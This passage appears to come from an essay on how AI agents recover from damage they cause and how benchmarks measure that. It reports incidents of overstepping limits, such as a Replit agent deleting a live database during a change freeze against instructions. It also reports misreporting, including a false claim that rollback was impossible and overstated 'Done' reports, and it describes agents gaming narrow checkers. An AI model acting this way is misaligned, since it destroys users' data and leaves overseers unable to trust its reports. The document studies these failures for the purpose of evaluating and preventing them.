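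A claim of successful recovery is easy to check, but to know that recovery is impossible, an agent would have to rule out every backup and service, including ones it has never heard of. Usually it can honestly say only that it does not know whether recovery is possible, and then list what it has tried and what it hasn't.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds software from written instructions. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that rollback would not work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. He concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options.

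The agent's false claim that recovery was impossible could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. A user who believes such a claim stops looking, and many services delete old backups after a few weeks. Even a 5% chance of recovery would have justified trying a rollback, because the attempt would have been a small burden compared with losing the data. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the claim.

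The accounts of William Baude, the law professor whose lecture notes Claude deleted, differ on a similar point. Baude came back from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted deleting his autumn 2026 syllabus and his 2023 notes. Claude also admitted that it had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes. The message was a fairly complete account of the damage and the unfinished task.

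In the Polish translation in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026), Claude said there was no way to restore the files. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that Claude acknowledged it had not restored them and suggested trying Dropbox, which worked. Both accounts could be right if Claude meant only that it could not restore the files itself. The wording matters because someone who reads "I can't restore them" may still look for the files elsewhere.

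Similarly, NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes a venture capitalist named Davidov, who lost more than 15,000 family photographs when an agent deleted the wrong folder. The command bypassed the computer's Trash, and standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff helped him recover the photographs through a feature of iCloud, its online storage service. In all three cases, the data was recovered by a method that the agent had overlooked or could not use itself. Three news stories are too few to show how often this happens, but they are a good reason for an agent to list the services that might hold a copy before it calls anything lost.

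### Developers' rules

AI companies have included some of this advice in their guidelines for model behavior. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to avoid unintended side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse, and to tell users about any side effects they expected. It also recommended making actions easier to reverse where possible, for example by backing up a file before overwriting it.

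Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be especially careful about destructive actions, because the moment before one is generally when stopping for a person's confirmation is most worthwhile. Since waiting can take a lot of time on a long task, Claude should also look for ways to keep working, such as asking someone a question in the meantime or making choices that are clear and reversible. Both documents are consistent with the calculations above, though neither gives numbers for when to ask.

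Written rules work only if the model follows them. Claude deleted Baude's files ten months after Anthropic published its constitution. The Replit agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, and according to Fortune, it admitted violating them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded mainly with technical changes. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent but gives it no way to change their code.

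## Measuring whether a restoration succeeded

The simplest way to check a restoration is to compare the result with the old state, but this can give the wrong answer. If an evaluator compares the agent's settings file with the 09:00 text, a repair passes only if it deletes the colleague's `retries = 3`, which a good repair would keep. Comparing the whole machine would fail every repair, because the clock and logs have changed since 09:00. Comparing only the visible part can miss real differences.

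Bang and colleagues get round hidden differences by testing behaviour. They record an agent completing a task and replay its actions several times to make sure they always succeed. Then they stop a replay partway, let a model spoil the state, and have the agent under test try to get back before they replay the remaining actions. The recovery counts if the recovered screen matches the earlier one and the task still ends successfully. They compared the method's verdicts with those of 12 people. The full method beat a version without the screen comparison in 82% of comparisons and a version without the replay in 63%, but beat GPT-5.4's own judgement in only 54%.

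EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-source agent tested, recovered the earlier state less than 1% of the time without being told to. Across all the agents, explicitly telling them to recover and showing them a picture of the earlier screen raised success by about 18 percentage points. The replay can still miss damage that the remaining actions never touch. For example, replaying edits to a slide show won't reveal that an unrelated photograph was deleted.

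### Five measures

A fuller evaluation needs five separate measures.

| Measure | What the evaluator checks | For the settings file |
|---|---|---|
| The damage is gone | Whatever the damage changed now matches an acceptable target | The file has the right port and the service uses it |
| Later work survives | Legitimate changes made after the damage are still there | `retries = 3` is still in the file |
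| Nothing else changed | Everything outside the repair is as the agent found it | The timeout, other files and other programs are the same |
| Residue is accounted for | The agent has removed, compensated for or reported any remaining effects of the damage or the repair | The agent has dealt with the 11:30 list of services, which left this one out |
| The report is true | The agent's account agrees with the evaluator's own record | The agent says where the port number came from and what it didn't fix |

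Suppose two agents try the noon request. Agent A copies the 09:00 backup over the file, restarts the service and reports that it has restored everything and nothing was lost. Agent B copies only the port line from the backup, restarts the service and reports exactly what it did. Neither notices that another program sent out a faulty list at 11:30.

| Check | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| File equals the 09:00 text | Pass | Fail |
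| The damage is gone | Pass | Pass |
| Later work survives | Fail | Pass |
| Nothing else changed | Pass | Pass |
| Residue is accounted for | Fail | Fail |
| The report is true | Fail | Pass |

The equality test ranks the worse repair higher. Agent B still has work left, but its user has lost nothing and has an accurate account of the repair. Averaging the five results would hide such differences, so an evaluator should report each result separately and call the restoration complete only if it passes all five.

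Ordinary tests often miss the loss of later work. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stops a coding agent partway through a task and continues from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after changing something relevant, such as a colleague's code. To pass, the agent has to finish the task and keep any work that is still valid. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 17 systems, succeeded in 67% of undisturbed runs and 25% of changed ones. In one case, a collaborator added an interface to Django, a web framework. GPT-5.6 Sol used the interface at first but removed it while fixing the original problem, and all 39 original tests still passed.

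A check can also miss extra changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) checks only for the requested result, so an agent that also creates a second record still passes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents 507 business tasks, compares the whole final database with a reference version and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

Unwanted changes can remain even after a recovery that follows standard instructions. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, used scripts to make 22 typical mistakes on four database systems, then followed the vendors' minimum backup and recovery instructions. This restored every protected row. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes was still there after the recovery, because the backup covered the application's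 data but not the list of accounts.

The evaluator also needs an independent record to check the agent's report against. Kaya and colleagues ran a further 9,468 trials in which small open-weight models worked on nine database systems. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable description of what had happened, usually because the agent ran out of turns before it could report. At least 4% of the reports agents did write missed or denied the change. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents reviewing a set of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), one agent reported "Done" after putting its work in the wrong copy of a project, and 69.3%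 of the unfaithful claims overstated how well the task had gone.

### Recovering from a lost reply

Several tests from 2026 measure parts of restoration. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, wanted to separate recovery from general ability, since an agent that can't do a job at all will also fail when something goes wrong during it. They run each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with an injected fault. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeds in the normal run of pair $i$, and $F_i$ be 1 if it succeeds in the run with the fault. The conditional recovery rate is

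$$\text{CRSR} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

In the main study, the fault was a lost acknowledgement. For example, a payment server charges a customer but its reply never arrives, so the agent sees only an error and may charge the customer again. The evaluators therefore check the history of effects as well as the final state.

Two small, fairly old models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted 12 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and messaging. Each normal run was paired with a run that contained a fault. The models succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs (84%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs, they also succeeded in the run with the fault, which gives a conditional recovery rate of 47%. When the system simply retried after an error, 53% of trials produced a duplicate effect. Newer models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about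 80% of normal runs and recovered in about 21% of the pairs where the normal run succeeded.

The timing of the fault made a large difference. The table gives the conditional recovery rate of the two newer models on the four workflows where all three timings were possible.

| When the fault happened | Retry after an error | Check the outcome before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
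| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, with the reply lost | 43% | 75% |

In another experiment with the newer models, Sah and colleagues altered every service so that it recognised and ignored repeated requests. This raised the recovery rate after a lost reply to 97% across all 12 workflows, compared with 33% when only some services did this. So the score partly measures the tools an agent is given. The results also come from only 12 workflows, and repeating each one many times doesn't show how agents would do on others.

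UndoBench has so far tested very little undoing. None of its tasks requires the agent to restore something that has been lost. Sah and colleagues compared only methods that retry an action or avoid repeating it, leaving out snapshots and compensating actions.

### Noticing hidden damage

An agent has to notice that something is wrong before it can restore anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. Because people chose which cases to make public, these figures don't show how often agents behave this way.

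Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a file system that shows an agent which files each command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier snapshot. The changes become permanent only when the user accepts them. To test it, they wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a program meant to check code for errors that instead deletes source files. In some tasks the agent could read the script beforehand, and in others the damage came from a compiled program with no source code. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody told it to look for damage.

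With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without YoloFS, the same agent failed in 10 tasks, and in the other it asked the user before going ahead.

In the three tasks where it didn't undo the damage, the agent had seen the changes but thought they were part of the job. A deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. An installation script overwrote the project's settings with production defaults, and the agent called the new content "safe and expected". A tool for fixing settings reset two files, and the agent accepted this as a fix. Each time, the agent had the old version and could have restored it with one command, but it didn't know the owner wanted that version and couldn't have learned this from a list of changed files.

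YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results*, a page on the project's website, reports 11 out of 11 under the heading "Caught the damage". This includes the three tasks in which the agent accepted the changes, because the user could still have rejected them. That figure therefore measures the whole system with an attentive user; the agent's own score is 8 out of 11.

The tasks are also small, with projects of 10 to 41 lines, and nobody else edits the files. In a large project, an agent would see long lists of legitimate changes and would more easily miss a deleted file.

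### Undoing an agent's changes to its own software

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that modify the software around their own model, such as its settings, instructions and tools. For each of 600 tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b wrote a change and a program to undo it. The undo program could save old values before the change.

One successful undo is weak evidence, because a program that always sets a timeout to 30 will appear to work if the old value was 30. Sah and colleagues therefore tested each change and its undo from many different starting states, including 40 that the model never saw. The model's programs passed only if they succeeded in at least 19 of 20 trials in each of two groups of unseen states. The comparison ignored meaningless differences, such as file timestamps, but allowed no other change outside the area the modification was meant to affect.

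Sah and colleagues set aside 122 of the 600 tasks because the change didn't do what the task required. The undo failed for 197 of the remaining 478, or 41%. Including the 122 tasks in the total would understate the failure rate.

Most of these failures occurred because the model had to write its undo programs with a limited set of commands. The commands covered settings, instructions, tools and the choice of model, but could not, for example, put a chain of processing steps back in order. Sah and colleagues wrote a conventional program to search for solutions using information the model lacked. It could undo 48 of the 197 changes with the original commands and 191 with a larger set. With the larger set and up to four attempts, the model produced a working undo for 180. None of the 197 failures came from the 100 tasks that only changed settings, so an edit like the one to the port line was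 easy to undo if the agent prepared in advance.

A separate experiment with 300 new tasks added a legitimate change between the first change and the undo. To succeed, a method had to remove the first change, keep the later one and leave everything else alone. These requirements are the first three of the five measures.

| Method | Later change in a different area | Later change in the same area |
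|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0% | 0% |
| Restore saved values only where the first change had an effect | 100% | 53% |
| Run the model's undo program | 81% | 44% |

Restoring the full snapshot failed every time because it also removed the later change. The model's undo program never succeeded where the narrower saved copy failed. When an agent can save the affected values beforehand, that seems simpler and more reliable than asking a model to write an undo program.

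### When the thing restored behaves randomly

Some restored systems, such as Wang and Qi's airline agent, behave differently from one run to the next, so a different outcome after a restoration doesn't prove that anything is still wrong. The evaluator first has to run the unchanged agent twice to measure how often the two runs produce the same outcome.

Let $\rho$ be the share of test tasks that end the same way before the change and after the undo, and let $\rho_0$ be the share that end the same way in two runs with no change between them. The evaluator computes $\rho - \rho_0$, which was zero for the saved instructions.

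A difference of zero in a small sample could still be luck. An ordinary significance test can't rule this out, because it can miss a real difference when the sample is small. An equivalence test starts by assuming a difference large enough to matter and requires evidence against it. The evaluator chooses the largest difference that would not matter, here 0.05, or one task in 20. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true difference below −0.05 and one above +0.05. Wang and Qi could rule out both (p = 0.007), with a 95% confidence interval of −0.038 to 0.038.

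This result was expected because the restored instructions were identical to the originals. It mainly shows that the method can detect a perfect restoration. The margin also has to suit the task, because one different outcome in 20 may be harmless in a chat about luggage but unacceptable for refunds.

A model wrote three undos without a saved copy. They fell 8, 15 and 23 percentage points below the unchanged agent's level. The platform's approval check rejected all three, so none would have gone live.

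Wang and Qi also measured how changes to the instructions affected task outcomes while they were in force. Three changes that had passed the approval check altered the outcome of 24% to 28% of tasks, compared with 8% when the instructions stayed the same. Across the three, 18 outcomes went from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so the average success rate hardly moved. Comparing only averages would have missed almost all of the effect. Restoring the instructions doesn't reverse those outcomes, which customers have already received.

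### Whether the original was really hidden

These tests differ most in what the agent could know about the original.

| Test | What the agent had of the original | Later work tested | Agent's account checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | A picture of the earlier screen, when told to recover | No | No |
| Sah and colleagues, UndoBench | Nothing had been lost | No | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | A snapshot from before each command | No | No |
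| Sah and colleagues, EvoUndo | Old values, if its program saved them | In one experiment | Only its list of affected areas |
| Wang and Qi, saved copy | The complete old instructions | No | No |
| Wang and Qi, new undo | No copy | No | No |

Only in the last row did the agent have to work out a lost original, and that row consists of three very similar undos. The command-line and commit-sorting tasks described earlier don't fill this gap, because nearly the whole original survives on the disk in Terminal-Bench's recovery tasks, and AtomicCommitBench hides the original history but involves no damage. High scores on the existing tests are therefore good evidence that agents can use saved copies, but little evidence of how well they infer a state that nobody saved.

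### Building a test with a hidden original

None of these tests combines a hidden original with the five measures. The design proposed below does, using parts of existing work.

The evaluator first creates an original and stores it where the agent can't reach it. Files from public projects are a poor choice, because a model may have memorised them during training. Drawing the hidden values at random with known probabilities is safer, but the agent needs a fair chance to learn those probabilities, for instance from a folder of other servers' settings files. The author of each original should also write down what they meant it to contain, so the evaluator can recognise errors in the original, such as a mistyped timeout.

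Next, a program with known rules damages the file. In some cases it deletes a line regardless of its value, and in others it deletes lines that repeat a default. The evaluator then adds later work and decides which traces to leave. Because the evaluator knows every probability, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the best performance any agent could achieve.

The table uses the lost database port as an example, with the earlier probabilities and penalties of 10 for a wrong port, 4 for leaving the port out and 1 for asking a question. In this example, the agent gets only one try, so saving a copy first doesn't reduce the penalty.

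| What the agent can find | Best guess | How often it is right | Best action if the user knows the port | Best action if nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 5432 | 75% | Ask | Write 5432 |
| One log fragment | 5432 | 60% | Ask | Write 5432 or leave it out (equal) |
| The fragment and a backup of the same log | 5432 | 60% | Ask | Write 5432 or leave it out (equal) |
| Two independent fragments | 5433 | 51% | Ask | Leave it out |
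| One fragment, and proof that a tool removed a likely default | 5432 | 93% | Write 5432 | Write 5432 |
| The database still running on its old port | The port in use | 100% | Write that port | Write that port |

The evaluator should compare each score with the best score possible from the traces available. An agent that guesses correctly 60% of the time from one log fragment, when no one could do better, has performed better by this measure than one that is right 70% of the time with no traces, when a higher score was possible.

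The cases without traces also reveal leaks. If agents name the right port in 90 of 100 such cases when they should average at most 75, they have almost certainly found the answer somewhere.

Each case should run twice, as in UndoBench, but here the agent would see the original in only one of the runs. An agent that fails even when it can see the original has trouble carrying out repairs. If it succeeds only in that run, it has trouble inferring what the original was.

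In many cases, a test should accept more than one result. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) defines success as reaching any state in an approved set while preserving relevant existing state. For the noon request, the set could include a file with the timeout still at 300 and one with it corrected to 30, provided the agent reports the correction.

People may disagree about what belongs in the set. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of plans for recovering from harm caused by an agent. On 130 pairs judged by two people, agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value, though careless rating may explain some of it. Several people should therefore agree on the set before any agent takes the test, and evaluators should drop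 the cases those people can't settle.

The test should include cases where asking the user is the right choice and cases where it is wasteful. A simulated user would know the port in only some cases, and each question would take one point off the agent's score. An agent that always asked would lose points needlessly whenever it could have found the answer in the running database, while one that never asked would lose more when the traces were ambiguous.

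The evaluator can also check the agent's stated confidence. About 60% of the ports it gives with 60% confidence should be right. This check needs many cases, because with only 100, chance alone could easily produce anything from 50% to 70%.

Such a test would still be artificial, because real damage follows no published rules and real owners don't write down what they meant. A good score would show that an agent can reason from traces when it has the right information about the damage, but not that it can work out what kind of damage occurred in an unfamiliar system.

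### Passing the check without restoring the thing

An agent can pass any test by restoring only what the checker compares. If the checker reads only the settings file, the agent can restore the port line and leave the service stopped. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards a narrow check will favour any behaviour that passes it.

UndoBench contains a milder example. In its main study, the change had always gone through before the reply was lost, so never retrying was always correct. On seven workflows where the agent had no way to see the outcome, a method that didn't retry recovered in every case that the agent could normally handle. The runs in which the fault comes before the change are therefore necessary, because an agent that always gave up would leave the job undone in them.

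EvoUndo blocks two obvious tricks. A model could make its change easy to undo by making the change do nothing, so Sah and colleagues freeze the change before the model repairs the undo. A model could also understate the change's scope in its list of effects, so that the checker applies looser rules or skips the unlisted effects. The system therefore measures the effects itself and rejects any list that leaves one out. In a trial, it caught all 300 deliberately incomplete lists.

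A hidden-original test could use similar protections. Before each run, the evaluator would record the contents of many unrelated files and choose some at random to check afterwards. The agent wouldn't know which files would be checked, so the safest way to pass would be to leave them all alone. The record of the agent's actions should be stored on a machine the agent can't write to. The evaluator should also penalise false alarms in the final report, or an agent could satisfy the residue measure by listing every problem it can think of.

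The checker needs testing as well. Wang and Qi took an AI judge that was supposed to penalise a certain property and removed that property from its input. In one setting the score stayed at 0.250 in all 40 runs, so the property had not been affecting the score, though the judge had produced no error. Sah and colleagues tested UndoBench's checkers on 72 artificial cases, including duplicated, missing and out-of-order actions, and the checkers classified all of them correctly. But when the team first calculated how often agents produced each effect exactly once, they got 0% because a program had left a field blank, and they had to rebuild the figure from the logs.

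Stricter checks can also reject good undo programs. In a further EvoUndo experiment, a program's results on hidden starting states counted only if it worked perfectly from every visible one. With two visible states, 16.8% of the accepted programs were unreliable. With 20, none were, but the share of tasks with a successful repair fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. For one kind of change, all 50 undo programs failed the visible check, although 32 of them were good enough to pass the hidden one.
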